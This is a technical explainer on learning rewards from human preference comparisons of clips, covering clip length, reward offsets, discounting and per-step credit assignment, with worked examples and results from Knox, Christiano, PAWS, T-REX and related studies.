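Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid task in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. An agent that arrives in two steps has a return of −2, and one that wanders for ten steps has a return of −10. If the reward model adds 2 to every reward, each step's reward becomes 1. The direct route then has a return of 2 and the wandering one a return of 10, so the agent gets the highest return by never reaching the goal. Comparing equally long clips from before the goal can't reveal this problem, because they tie with or without the extra 2.

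A constant in the other direction can make an agent end its episodes too soon. The table shows the three Walker2D robots from the start, again without the torque penalty.

| Behaviour | Steps | True reward per step | True return | Return after subtracting 2 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Walking steadily | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Lurching, then falling | 200 | 3 | 600 | 200 |

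If the reward model subtracts 2 from every reward, lurching forward and falling earns the highest total reward of the three behaviors. The order changes once the model subtracts more than 1.75, which is the 1,400-point difference between the two true returns divided by the 800-step difference between the two episode lengths. The more the episode lengths differ, the smaller the constant needed to reverse a given lead.

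### What a perfect rater leaves out

Knox and colleagues also studied raters who always pick the clip with the higher partial return. Their choices can fail to determine the best policy even when the constant is not the problem.

A reward model can match every clip label and still teach a robot the wrong behavior. Suppose a robot can give up immediately, for a penalty of 10, or carry on and finish in four steps. If the penalty is 2 per step, carrying on totals 8 and is the better choice. If it is 3 per step, carrying on totals 12 and the robot should give up. A perfect rater comparing three-step clips would give the same labels in both cases, because three steps of carrying on total 6 or 9, and both are less than the 10 for giving up. If the true penalty is 2 per step, a reward model that learned 3 could therefore match every label, but the robot trained on it would give up.

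A four-step clip would be long enough in this case, because the rater could see the whole route. But Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar task for any fixed clip length by making the route one step longer than the clip.

Longer routes make the problem worse. In the example, the labels are consistent with any penalty per step up to 3.33, and the top quarter of that range leads to the wrong choice. For a clip of *n* steps and a route of *T* steps, the share of the range that leads to the wrong choice is 1 − *n*/*T*. With 50-step clips and a 1,000-step route, that share is 95 per cent.

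Raters' choices reveal more about the size of a step penalty when the raters sometimes make mistakes. Under the standard formula, they prefer a three-step clip of carrying on to giving up 98 per cent of the time if the penalty is 2 per step, but only 73 per cent of the time if it is 3. With enough labels, the penalty can be estimated from how often raters choose each option. This works only if people's mistakes follow the formula, and Knox and colleagues call depending on it "an undesirable crutch".

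Chance causes a similar problem, which longer clips cannot solve because each clip still shows only one outcome. For example, an agent might choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is more than 10. But a perfect rater prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these preferences don't show whether the gamble is worth taking.

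Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid tasks where some cells gave a prize or a loss at random. They tried four combinations of prize and loss, with ten tasks per combination and 3,000 simulated labels per task. When the simulated raters made no mistakes, the partial-return model led to near-optimal behaviour in every task for two of the combinations and in none for the other two. When the raters made mistakes that followed the formula, the model also succeeded on one of the two combinations where it had failed. The regret model, fitted to labels from a simulated rater who judged by regret, succeeded every time.

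### Which discount factor?

Discounting shrinks only the rewards after the first step, so a rater would label one-step clips the same way under any discount factor. We therefore can't use those labels to infer which discount factor the rater has in mind.

The choice of discount factor can change which policy is best even when every reward is exactly right. Without a discount, the steady walker's return is 2,000 and the lurching robot's is 600. With γ at 0.99, the steady walker's return is about 200 and the lurching robot's is about 260, because the steady walker earns most of its reward late in the episode, where the discount is heavy.

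Longer clips contain a little evidence about discounting. With γ at 0.99, the last step of a 25-step clip still counts 79 per cent as much as the first. A researcher would need many pairs in which similar rewards arrive early in one clip and late in the other to detect such a small difference.

Christiano and colleagues do not discount rewards within a clip, although they train the agent on a discounted sum. They write that it would also be reasonable to discount explicitly or to infer the rater's discount function. Leaving out the discount probably does little harm over 1.5 seconds. The discount factor for the whole episode matters much more, and short clips provide little information about it.

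Knox and colleagues suspect it is best to use the rater's discounting both to fit the rewards and to train the agent, but they call their advice speculative. Nobody can observe a rater's discount factor, and research in psychology and economics has found that people usually don't discount future rewards by a constant factor per step. In hyperbolic discounting, a popular alternative model, a reward's value falls quickly at first and more slowly later. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms also need a lower discount factor than the task has, so a mismatch can arise even if the rater doesn't discount.

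Language models are the most prominent case of one-step clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the projects that fine-tuned models such as ChatGPT on human preferences treated a whole response as a single step. A constant added to every reward is harmless there, because each response gets one reward, however many words it has. But training then treats each response as if nothing came after it, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues call this an unexplained choice for chatbots, which hold conversations of many turns. If a developer added up the rewards over a conversation instead, a positive constant would favour longer conversations and a negative one would favour shorter conversations. The developer could not tell which constant is right from comparisons of single responses.

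### Keeping every episode the same length

The most direct way to deal with the constant is to stop episodes from ending early. In their robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues removed the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls and substituted a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid the loss of a life and the end of a game from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode even though the program still reset the game in the background.

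They gave a different reason for doing this. Ending an episode when the robot falls gives the agent a hint about the task, and they wanted all its guidance to come from the labels. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed-length episodes became common partly because the partial-return model does so badly without them.

In a fixed-length version of Walker2D, the lurching robot would spend its last 800 steps on the ground. Adding a constant to the reward at every step would then change its return and the steady walker's by the same amount. But the reward model would have to learn a reward for lying on the ground, so raters would need to see clips of it, and the computer would have to simulate hundreds of steps in which nothing useful happens.

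The remedy also assumes that the time after an episode's natural end has a sensible meaning. That meaning is easy to define for a fallen robot but less clear for a van that has delivered its parcel. If the van must wait at the destination, the reward for waiting determines how much an early arrival is worth. Knox and colleagues advise researchers who force episodes to a fixed length to explain what bias this introduces.

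### Choosing a constant without asking the raters

Other methods keep the labels unchanged and pick a constant by some rule. Christiano and colleagues normalised the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread, noting that the labels leave the position of the rewards "underdetermined". Because their episodes did not end early, adding a constant to every reward could not change which policy was best.

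When episodes can end early, normalising makes an average step worth exactly as much as having finished, which is wrong in both of the earlier examples. If most of the recorded Walker2D steps show steady walking, the average reward is about 2, and subtracting it makes falling the best policy. In the grid task, every step has a reward of −1, so normalising makes every step worth zero and the agent has no reason to reach the goal. The average also changes as the agent improves, so a policy that was best early in training may not be best later.

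PEBBLE passes each predicted reward through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. This limits the constant but doesn't determine it. If the fitted rewards run from −0.3 to 0.3, adding any constant from −0.7 to 0.7 to all of them keeps them within the bounds.

According to Knox and colleagues, Hejna and Sadigh's *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) uses *L2 regularisation*, which adds a penalty on squared values to the loss. If the penalty applies to the rewards themselves, it is smallest when the constant added to them makes them average zero, so this relies on the same assumption as normalising. A penalty on the network's weights also favours some constants, but it is harder to say which. Knox and colleagues note that the papers using normalisation, tanh or regularisation do not discuss the assumptions about the task behind these choices.

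### Showing clips that end early

Knox and colleagues instead set the reward for every step after the end of an episode to zero in advance, and include clips that run past the end of the episode. A three-step clip might show the van arriving on the first step, followed by two empty steps with zero reward.

Such a clip can reveal the constant, because the constant applies only to the steps before the end. In the grid task, a clip in which the agent arrives after one step has a partial return of −1, and a clip with three ordinary steps has a partial return of −3. The formula gives the early arrival an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. If the reward model has added 2 to every ordinary step, the partial returns become 1 and 3, and the predicted chance falls to 12 per cent, which contradicts the labels.

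To make these pairs for the delivery game, Knox and colleagues took clips that ended at a destination or a sheep. They dropped the first one or two moves, added the same number of empty steps at the end, and paired the result with the original clip.

Without pairs with early-ending clips, the partial-return model led to driving far worse than random. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1, it scored −12.7 with the first batch of human labels, while the regret model scored 0.999. Knox and colleagues got the same two scores when they removed only those pairs from the complete set of labels. Since the complete set led to near-optimal driving with either model, this is good evidence that the missing clips caused the failure.

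A van that never stops driving can score as low as −12.7 because Knox and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 for scoring. With that discount, losing 1 per move forever gives a return of −1,000, while a delivery earns at most 50. In a further test on 100 randomly generated grid tasks with simulated raters, leaving out early-ending clips again worsened the partial-return model's results but made no visible difference to the regret model's.

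Fixing the later rewards at zero also assumes that raters place no value on the time after the episode ends. If finishing one delivery frees the van for another paid job, a rater may value an early finish at more than the moves it saves. Knox and colleagues describe their method as a stopgap for this reason, and because the researcher sets the zero instead of learning it from the labels.

### Clips of different lengths

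Comparing clips of different lengths would also reveal the constant. If one clip has 60 steps and the other has 50, the constant adds 10*c* to the difference between their total rewards. But the formula then assigns zero reward to the ten missing steps, and a rater might not judge the shorter clip that way.

Suppose both clips show the same steady walk, with a true reward of 2 per step, and one clip is ten steps longer. Its partial return is higher by 20, so the formula predicts that raters will almost always prefer it. A person would more likely call the two equal, since the robots walk equally well. To fit that answer, the reward model has to give the ten extra steps a total reward of zero. Any slower walk then gets a negative reward, and a robot that has not yet learned to walk at full speed would get the highest return by falling over immediately. Raters are less likely to misunderstand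 clips that end early, because they can see why the action stopped.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that an unlimited number of clip comparisons would determine the reward of every possible step exactly, including the constant, if raters follow the standard formula. They assumed a known discount factor and zero reward after the end of an episode. Their result also depends on the length of the clips.

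The proof allows comparisons between clips of any length, even between a single step and an empty clip. The empty clip has a partial return of zero, so if the step is preferred 73 per cent of the time, its reward must be 1. It is hard to imagine how a person would make such a comparison. Skalse and colleagues left open what happens when clips have a minimum or maximum length. Their result does not apply to the usual procedure, in which clips have one fixed length and never run past the end of an episode, because comparing such clips cannot determine the constant.

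### Comparing whole episodes

Comparisons of whole episodes determine less about the rewards of single steps, but the remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless. Suppose every state has a number Φ, and the reward model adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step, which is called *potential shaping*. Over a complete episode, the numbers for the states in between cancel, and the return changes only by −Φ(start state). If Φ is the same for all start states, every return changes by the same amount, so comparisons of complete episodes can't detect the change, but it doesn't affect the best policy.

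Skalse and colleagues proved that, if raters follow the formula, comparisons of whole episodes determine the rewards except for this kind of shaping and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach. Whole episodes of different lengths reveal the constant because it adds more to the longer episode's total. In theory, comparisons of whole episodes are therefore enough to find the best policy in the same environment, while comparisons of equally long clips may not be. The rewards of unreachable steps could matter if someone reused the reward model in a different environment.

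Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, reach a similar conclusion for an agent that is still learning. Their algorithm runs two policies from the same start and receives one label comparing the two complete runs. Under technical assumptions about the reward and the environment, they prove that the value of the learned policy approaches that of the best one in the long run. Labelers still have to watch whole episodes, and a label still provides less information when one run is clearly better.

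Theoretical work has also had to account for preference labels giving information only about differences in return. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a term to the loss for trajectory comparisons to keep the algorithm from overestimating the best achievable return. Other work, such as *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), assumes that all compared trajectories have the same fixed number of steps.

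### When raters judge by regret

If people judge clips by regret, meaning how much the actions gave up compared with the best ones, the sums can be better than the formula gives reason to expect. Knox and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when a researcher fits the partial-return model to such labels. The fitted number for each step is then an estimate of that step's negated regret. Ideally, it is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action.

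In a deterministic task, these numbers add up well over an episode because regret and return rank complete runs from the same start in the same order. The discount factor no longer affects the best policy, because the best achievable sum from every state is zero. An agent doesn't need to look ahead, since it can pick the action with the highest number in each state. Knox and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm learned faster from these numbers than from the true reward. They suggest this may be why the partial-return model often works well in practice, although it describes human judgment poorly.

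However, the fit still leaves the constant *c* open, so the best action in a state may get 0.3 or −0.3 instead of zero. Whether this matters depends on *loops*, stretches of behaviour that start and end in the same state. In a task without discounting, an agent can repeat a loop with a positive total reward for ever instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent always does better by finishing. A van that drives one cell away and comes back on ordinary road gives up 2 in total. Adding the constant to both steps makes the loop worth 2*c* − 2, which is positive once *c* is greater than 1.

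Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid tasks with simulated raters who judged by regret. They compared an agent that chose the action with the highest learned number in each state with one that maximised the sum of those numbers. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the better agent could be predicted from the sign of the best loop's total and whether the best policy ends the episode.

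Including early-ending clips moved the numbers for the best actions closer to zero, especially with more labels, but not to zero. Knox and colleagues could not say what makes the best loop's total positive or negative in a given task, so a designer cannot know in advance whether the agent will seek the end of the episode or avoid it. Picking the action with the highest number in each state avoids the problem, because adding the same constant to every number doesn't change which is highest. But this is safe only if raters judge by regret. If they judge by partial return, the fitted numbers are ordinary rewards, and an agent that always takes the highest one ignores what happens afterwards.

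## Should every step in a clip count equally?

The standard preference formula gives every step in a clip the same weight. A label on a 50-step clip is therefore consistent with any division of credit among the steps that gives the right total.

Suppose a robot arm has to open a door. In a four-step clip, it reaches for the handle, bumps the door frame, grasps the handle and pulls. A rater prefers this to a clip in which the arm stays still and every step has a reward of zero. The table shows three sets of rewards that are consistent with this preference.

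| | Reach | Bump | Grasp | Pull | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rater had in mind | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| All credit to the bump | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three sets of rewards give the first clip an 88 per cent chance of being preferred, but they would lead the agent to behave differently. With the rewards in the last row, the agent would earn the most reward by repeatedly hitting the door frame.

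A further comparison can tell the three sets of rewards apart. Suppose another clip shows the arm reaching for two steps, then grasping and pulling, without the bump. Under the three sets, this clip has a 73, 50 and 12 per cent chance of beating the first one. But if the arm always bumps the frame just before it grasps the handle, nearly every clip contains both steps or neither, and it is hard to tell which of the two deserves the credit, even with many labels. Longer clips make this worse because more steps appear together. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who mostly compared whole trajectories, suspect that this problem caused the noise in their results.

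### Learning a weight for each step

People may not add up a clip evenly in the first place. A fall can outweigh everything around it, and a rater may judge one moment by what happened earlier. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the partial return with a weighted score:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

A step's reward *r* depends on the clip up to that step, and its weight *w* depends on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, calculates both. For each step, it divides its attention among all the steps in the clip, in shares that add up to 1. A step's weight is the average share it receives.

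Because the weights add up to 1, the score is a weighted average of the rewards, not a sum. This makes little difference if all clips have the same length. But if one robot earns 0.1 more reward than the other at every step, its score is 0.1 higher whether the clip has 10 steps or 100, so longer clips do not make the answer more predictable.

Kim and colleagues trained agents on existing recordings and labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of clips per task themselves. The table gives average scores on a scale where 100 is about expert level, except for the robot arm, where it gives success rates in per cent.

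| Task | Plain sum | History, equal weights | History and learned weights | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

The gain was largest in the maze, where the robot's direction matters. In two example clips, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. The method also taught a hopping robot to do double backflips from 300 labels. A reward model without history failed to teach this. The robot's state in mid-air doesn't show whether it is on its first or second rotation.

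Later tests found a smaller advantage for Preference Transformer. In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) reran both methods on the hopping and walking tasks. The plain sum averaged 78 and Preference Transformer 81. The gap had shrunk from 21 points to 3, mostly because the plain sum did better than before. They note that details such as reward normalisation can greatly affect performance. In the *PAWS* experiments on ten robot-arm tasks, with 500 simulated labels per task, Preference Transformer succeeded 74 per cent of the time and a method based on the plain sum 71 per cent.

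Preference Transformer also uses the weights only to predict labels, and the agent trains on the unweighted rewards. Suppose a fall and a slight wobble both have a reward of −1, but the fall has a weight of 0.5 and the wobble 0.01. The fall counts 50 times as much in predicting the rater's choice, but the agent receives the same −1 for each.

Newer methods build the weights into the rewards. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a transformer to predict how the environment changes and used its attention to each state as a measure of importance. They divided each clip's predicted return among its steps in proportion to importance. If a clip's predicted return is 2 and pulling the handle has a weight of 0.6, the target reward for pulling is 1.2. The method assumes that states that matter for prediction also matter to people, which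 Verma and Metcalf list as a limitation.

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead bases the weights on a comparison with recordings of experts. In tests with 200 labels, results got worse as the researchers made the weights more equal. This is direct evidence against equal weights, but the method needs expert recordings, which are not available for every task. Using the weights to divide up the partial return, as Verma and Metcalf did, worked less well, and the researchers point out that the extra training target can conflict with the labels.

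### Rewards with a memory

Sometimes the same state and action deserve different rewards on different occasions. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a treasure that has value only if the agent has already picked up a key. The state contains only the agent's position, so a reward model that receives only the state and action must give the same reward for reaching the treasure with or without the key.

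Their solution adds a memory *h*, which a second function δ updates at every step:

reward = R(state, action, *h*)

new *h* = δ(old *h*, state, action)

Both functions are parts of a neural network called an LSTM, which carries information forward from step to step. In the key task, the memory only has to record whether the agent has visited the key. In another task, it has to track time, because the treasure gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step after that.

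On the key task, the mean squared error in predicted returns was 7.76 without memory and 0.39 with it. The agent also needs the memory, because it can't decide whether to fetch the key without knowing if it already has one, so Early and colleagues added the memory to the state the agent receives. Agents that received the true reward but not the missing information did poorly.

These experiments used simulated labels that gave each episode's return as a number, which is much more informative than a choice between two clips. Whole episodes also let the memory start from a known point. If a clip starts at step 60, after the agent has picked up the key, nothing in the clip shows that the agent has it. The timer task would be just as hard, because the clip wouldn't show that 60 steps had already passed. Preference Transformer has the same limitation, since its rewards depend only on as many past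 steps as a clip contains.

Adding memory also doesn't always improve results with human labels. Kim and colleagues tested an LSTM based on Early and colleagues' design (the "history, equal weights" column in the table above). It did better than the plain sum on hopping and walking but worse with the robot arm.

### Rewards that depend on what follows

A rater who has watched a whole clip may judge its first steps by how things turned out. Gao and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket. If a clip shows someone buying a ticket and winning, a rater will probably prefer it to a clip where nobody buys one. The plain sum can then give part of the credit for the win to the purchase, and the agent learns that buying tickets is good in general.

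Their method, Hindsight Preference Learning, makes the reward for each step depend on the next *k* steps of the clip:

score = sum of r(state, action | next *k* steps)

Buying a ticket can then have a high reward when a win follows and a low one when it doesn't. When the agent trains, the future is unknown, so the method averages over what might follow:

reward = average of r(state, action | future) over possible futures

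A neural network learns from a large set of unlabelled recordings to estimate how likely each future is. Suppose a gamble has a 10 per cent chance of success, with a reward of 2 if it succeeds and −2 if it fails. Its average reward is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.6, so it looks worse than a safe choice worth 0.

Gao and colleagues tested a gamble with these odds, using four labelled pairs in which the gamble succeeded more often than it failed. They fitted both kinds of reward model 500 times from random starting points. Every fitted model predicted all four labels correctly, but the plain sum gave the gamble a higher reward than the safe choice in almost half of its runs, while Hindsight Preference Learning consistently favoured the safe choice.

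This doesn't mean that half the agents would have gambled. Suppose the plain-sum model gives 1 for gambling, 1 for the good outcome and −3 for the bad one. The total is again 2 for success and −2 for failure, and the expected total for gambling is 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.6. An agent that looks ahead would still choose the safe option, although the reward for the first step favors gambling. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may find the best policy anyway.

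On the four hopping and walking tasks with human labels, Hindsight Preference Learning averaged 90, compared with 81 for Preference Transformer and 78 for the plain sum. Including more future steps generally helped up to a point, after which results fluctuated or declined, probably because long futures are hard to represent. Clip length also limits how much of the future the method can use, since steps near the end of a clip have few later steps to learn from.

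The averages also depend on whose behavior was recorded. If the recorded drivers usually crashed after overtaking, overtaking would get a low reward even for an agent that could do it safely.

### Updating the agent on whole clips

*PAWS* avoids dividing up the credit by training the agent on the total scores of clips instead of the scores of single steps.

It starts by fitting a score to each step, in the usual way, so that the totals predict which clip wins. The score is meant to be the action's *advantage*, which is its regret with the sign reversed. *PAWS* then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions and gives every action in a clip the same weight:

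weight = exp(total score of the clip / λ)

The number λ controls how selective the training is. When λ is 1, clips with total scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 have weights of 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 0.4, so the best clip gets 64 per cent of the total weight. A very large λ makes the weights nearly equal, and a very small one gives nearly all the weight to the best clip.

The researchers choose λ to reach a target *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For these four clips it is about 2.1, roughly as if two of them counted fully and the others not at all. The target is 10 per cent of the clips for the robot-arm tasks and 30 per cent for walking and running.

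In the door example, every row of the table totals 2, so with λ at 1 every step gets a weight of 7.4 whichever row the model learns. If *PAWS* used single-step scores and the model learned the last row, the bump would get a weight of 7.4 and every other step a weight of 1. However, updating on the whole clip also trains the agent to copy the bump. The agent learns to avoid it only if other clips show a better action in the same situation and have higher totals.

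Across ten robot-arm tasks with 500 simulated labels each, agents updated on whole clips succeeded 78 per cent of the time. Agents updated on single steps succeeded 63 or 67 per cent of the time, depending on the type of network that produced the scores. With only 50 labels, whole-clip agents succeeded 51 to 52 per cent of the time and single-step agents 40 to 44 per cent. Agents that imitated recorded actions, without any scores, succeeded 46 per cent of the time, which was better than the single-step agents did with 50 labels.

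In another test, the researchers fitted the scores once, using 500 labels for 64-step clips, then shortened only the clips used to update the agent.

| Steps per update clip | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 78.2% |
| 32 | 75.8% |
| 16 | 69.9% |
| 8 | 64.3% |

The labels and the fitted scores were the same in every row, so a lack of information in the labels cannot explain the fall. Halving the clip length reduced performance by only 2.4 percentage points, but eight-step clips did hardly better than single steps, which achieved 63 per cent with the same type of network.

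More labels don't necessarily solve the problem. In another experiment, the researchers used 10,000 labels for 64-step clips and more for shorter clips, keeping the amount of labelled footage about the same. Single-step updates still did much worse as clips got longer, with most of the decline occurring by about 16 steps, while whole-clip updates were much more stable. All the labels came from the same pool of 1,000 clips. Even if the labels determined every clip's total score exactly, 1,000 totals would not be enough to determine 64,000 separate step scores.

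The researchers also checked whether the trained policies had learned which steps were good. Within each clip, they ranked the actions twice, by how likely an expert policy was to take them and by how likely the trained policy was. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.22 for policies updated on whole clips and 0.05 for those updated on single steps, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. An agent trained with equal weights within a clip can still learn something about individual steps, because good actions appear more often in clips with high totals. But an average of 0.22 is weak, and the correlations behind it ranged from −0.26 for pulling a lever to 0.57 for closing a tap. On the lever task, whole-clip updates gave a lower correlation than single-step updates.

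The recordings suited the method because they came from four policies of different skill, so most clips were fairly good or fairly bad throughout. The researchers expect single-step weights to do better if good and bad actions are mixed at random within each clip, and they suggest learning how to vary the weights inside a clip in future work.

They also tested the method with labels from ten people, who each compared 50 pairs of clips per task. In the door-opening task, the better version of *PAWS* succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for Preference Transformer, the next best method. In the button-pressing task, the figures were 57 and 55 per cent, too close to show a real difference.

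*PAWS* suggests that language models have the same problem when people compare whole responses but training adjusts the model one token, or piece of a word, at a time. This applies if the reward model gives each token a separate reward. If each response gets a single reward, as in the projects that Knox and colleagues describe, the reward model scores whole responses, just as people compared them.

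### Cutting up behaviour after people have judged it

A researcher can also show raters long recordings and train the reward model on shorter pieces. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that starts with a ranking of whole episodes. T-REX cuts a snippet from each of two episodes and assumes that the snippet from the higher-ranked episode is better.

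This produces a lot of training data from few judgments. Ranking 12 episodes of an Atari game takes at most 66 comparisons, and T-REX used such a ranking to make 6,000 pairs of snippets. Each snippet was 50 to 100 observations long. With rankings based on the true score, its agents beat the best of the 12 episodes in seven of eight games. When people ranked the episodes, 59 to 88 per cent of their majority answers were correct, depending on the game, and the agents still beat the best episode in five of the eight.

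Brown and colleagues call the labels on snippets noisy. In a test with a hopping robot, T-REX still worked when up to about 15 per cent of the comparisons between episodes were wrong. That figure doesn't include errors from cutting episodes into snippets, which occur when a snippet is better than its rival but comes from a worse episode.

In the earlier Walker2D example, the steady walker has the higher return because the lurching robot falls. But a 50-step snippet of lurching has a partial return of 150, compared with 100 for steady walking. By partial return, the inherited label, which favors the steady walker, is wrong for every pair of snippets. It is still useful because the lurching led to the fall.

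Labels inherited from whole episodes are less useful when a brief event decides which episode is better. Suppose two robot arms do the same thing for 950 steps, and then one drops a cup and spends the last 50 steps trying to pick it up. Only about 5 per cent of 50-step snippets include any of those last steps. The other snippets look the same in both episodes but get opposite labels. These conflicting labels add noise, and with only a few episodes the reward model may learn to rely on an irrelevant difference between them.

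In games, a late snippet from a poor episode may show more progress than an early one from a good episode. T-REX therefore never starts the snippet from the better episode earlier than the one from the worse episode. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than random pairing, partly because it encourages rewards that rise as the game goes on. This can be a problem when lasting longer isn't the goal. In Pong, the fitted reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss, which Brown and colleagues attributed to overfitting to poor examples.

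In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on short snippets scored no points. Brown and colleagues switched to whole episodes, keeping only every third to sixth frame to make them manageable, and the agents then scored about seven times as much as the best recorded episode. The researchers don't explain why snippets failed, but progress in the race may be too slow to show up in a short snippet.

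Cutting episodes into equally long snippets also throws away the evidence that episodes of different lengths give about a constant added to every reward.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) crops labelled 60-step clips to between 45 and 55 steps. It makes a milder assumption than T-REX, because most of what the rater saw remains. It crops both clips to the same length, because the formula compares sums, but chooses their starting points separately.

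This cropping always keeps an event in the middle of a clip. If the program chooses lengths and starting points uniformly at random, it keeps an event ten steps before the end about 91 per cent of the time, but one on the last step only about 10 per cent of the time.

With 400 simulated labels on a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 2,500. Cropping was only part of the reason, because SURF also uses the reward model to label extra pairs when the model is at least 99 per cent confident. Park and colleagues tested cropping and the extra labelling separately on a walking task with 100 labels, and each improved the results.

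They also tried different amounts of cropping on the walking task, letting the length vary by 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps either way. Every setting beat no cropping, although 20 steps did slightly worse than 10. A steady gait is the easy case for cropping, so the result is weak evidence of how much cropping is safe when a single moment decides the rater's choice.

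## Which clip lengths have worked best in experiments?

Longer clips worked better in some experiments, while in others length hardly mattered or a medium length was best. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers held fixed. If every clip length gets the same number of labels, longer clips show the algorithm more behaviour, but if the rater watches the same total number of steps for every length, longer clips mean fewer labels.

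The table compares these two budgets with an hour of a person's time. Step counts include both clips in a pair. The last column assumes, as before, that the clips play side by side at 40 steps per second and that each answer takes 2.5 seconds on top of the viewing time.

| Steps per clip | Steps watched for 300 labels | Labels from 30,000 steps | Labels from an hour of a person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
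| 1 | 600 | 15,000 | 1,426 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 1,309 |
| 50 | 30,000 | 300 | 960 |
| 200 | 120,000 | 75 | 480 |

Going from single steps to 50-step clips doesn't change the number of labels if the budget is a fixed number of labels, but reduces it by 98 per cent if the budget is a fixed number of steps. If the budget is an hour of a person's time, the reduction is about a third. Under these assumptions, a budget of human time is more like a fixed number of labels when clips are much shorter than 100 steps, because the person spends most of the time answering, and more like a fixed number of steps when clips are much longer than that.

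### The same number of labels at every length

Knox and colleagues tested the widest range of label counts, with sets of 3 to 3,000 labels for each clip length. They used random versions of their delivery game and clips of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 steps. Each clip started in a random cell and followed random moves.

Their simulated raters judged clips by either partial return or regret. Some always picked the better clip, while others made mistakes at the rate the standard formula predicts. The researchers fitted rewards using each rater's preference model, then counted the grid worlds in which the agent learned to drive near-optimally. The number of worlds is 30 in their text but 100 in the figure captions.

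The table shows the rank correlation between clip length and success, calculated for each of the seven numbers of labels and then averaged. The correlation is 1 if longer clips always did better and 0 if there is no relationship.

| How the rater judged | Mistakes | Average correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | None | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Partial return | As in the formula | 0.51 | 0.016 |
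| Regret | None | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret | As in the formula | 0.47 | 0.016 |

The calculation used five of the lengths, which form ten pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.80 means the longer length did better in about nine of the ten pairs, and 0.25 means about six. A p-value of 0.016 is the lowest this test can give with seven correlations, and it occurs only if all seven are positive.

A rank correlation does not measure how much better the longer clips were. Knox and colleagues judged from the graphs that, for partial return, the gain was large without mistakes and smaller but visible with them. For regret, they saw no gain without mistakes and only a minor gain with them.

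Longer clips may have helped the partial-return model for two reasons. First, they provided more behaviour to learn from, since 3,000 pairs of 20-step clips contain 120,000 steps and 3,000 pairs of single steps contain only 6,000. Second, they were more likely to run past the end of an episode. Some maps had only 15 cells, so 20 random moves would often reach a cell that ends the episode, whereas a one-step clip can never end early.

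In the tests described earlier, only the partial-return model did worse without early-ending clips, which matches the pattern in the table. The length test did not separate the effect of early endings from the effect of showing more behaviour. If early endings explain much of the gain from longer clips, those clips should help less in robot tasks where every episode has the same length.

With raters who made no mistakes, the two preference models did about equally well on 20-step clips, but the regret model did better on most shorter clips. This fits the formula, because less of the return lies beyond the end of a longer clip. The result does not show which model describes people, because each model was trained with a rater whose preferences followed that model.

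Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) also found in *LEMUR* that longer clips did better. Their method trains a set of policies for several raters who want different things. They compared clips of 50, 35 and 1 steps, with at most 300 labels from each rater. One simulated rater preferred a running cheetah robot to go fast, and another preferred it to save energy.

Agents trained on the shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps. Agents trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving. These results are averages of five runs.

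Adikari and colleagues suggest that longer clips may have given the reward model more context. The extra data alone could also explain the result, because 300 pairs of 50-step clips contain 30,000 steps, while 300 pairs of single steps contain 600. Christiano and colleagues' single-frame test also held the number of labels fixed, at 700, so its result has the same two possible explanations.

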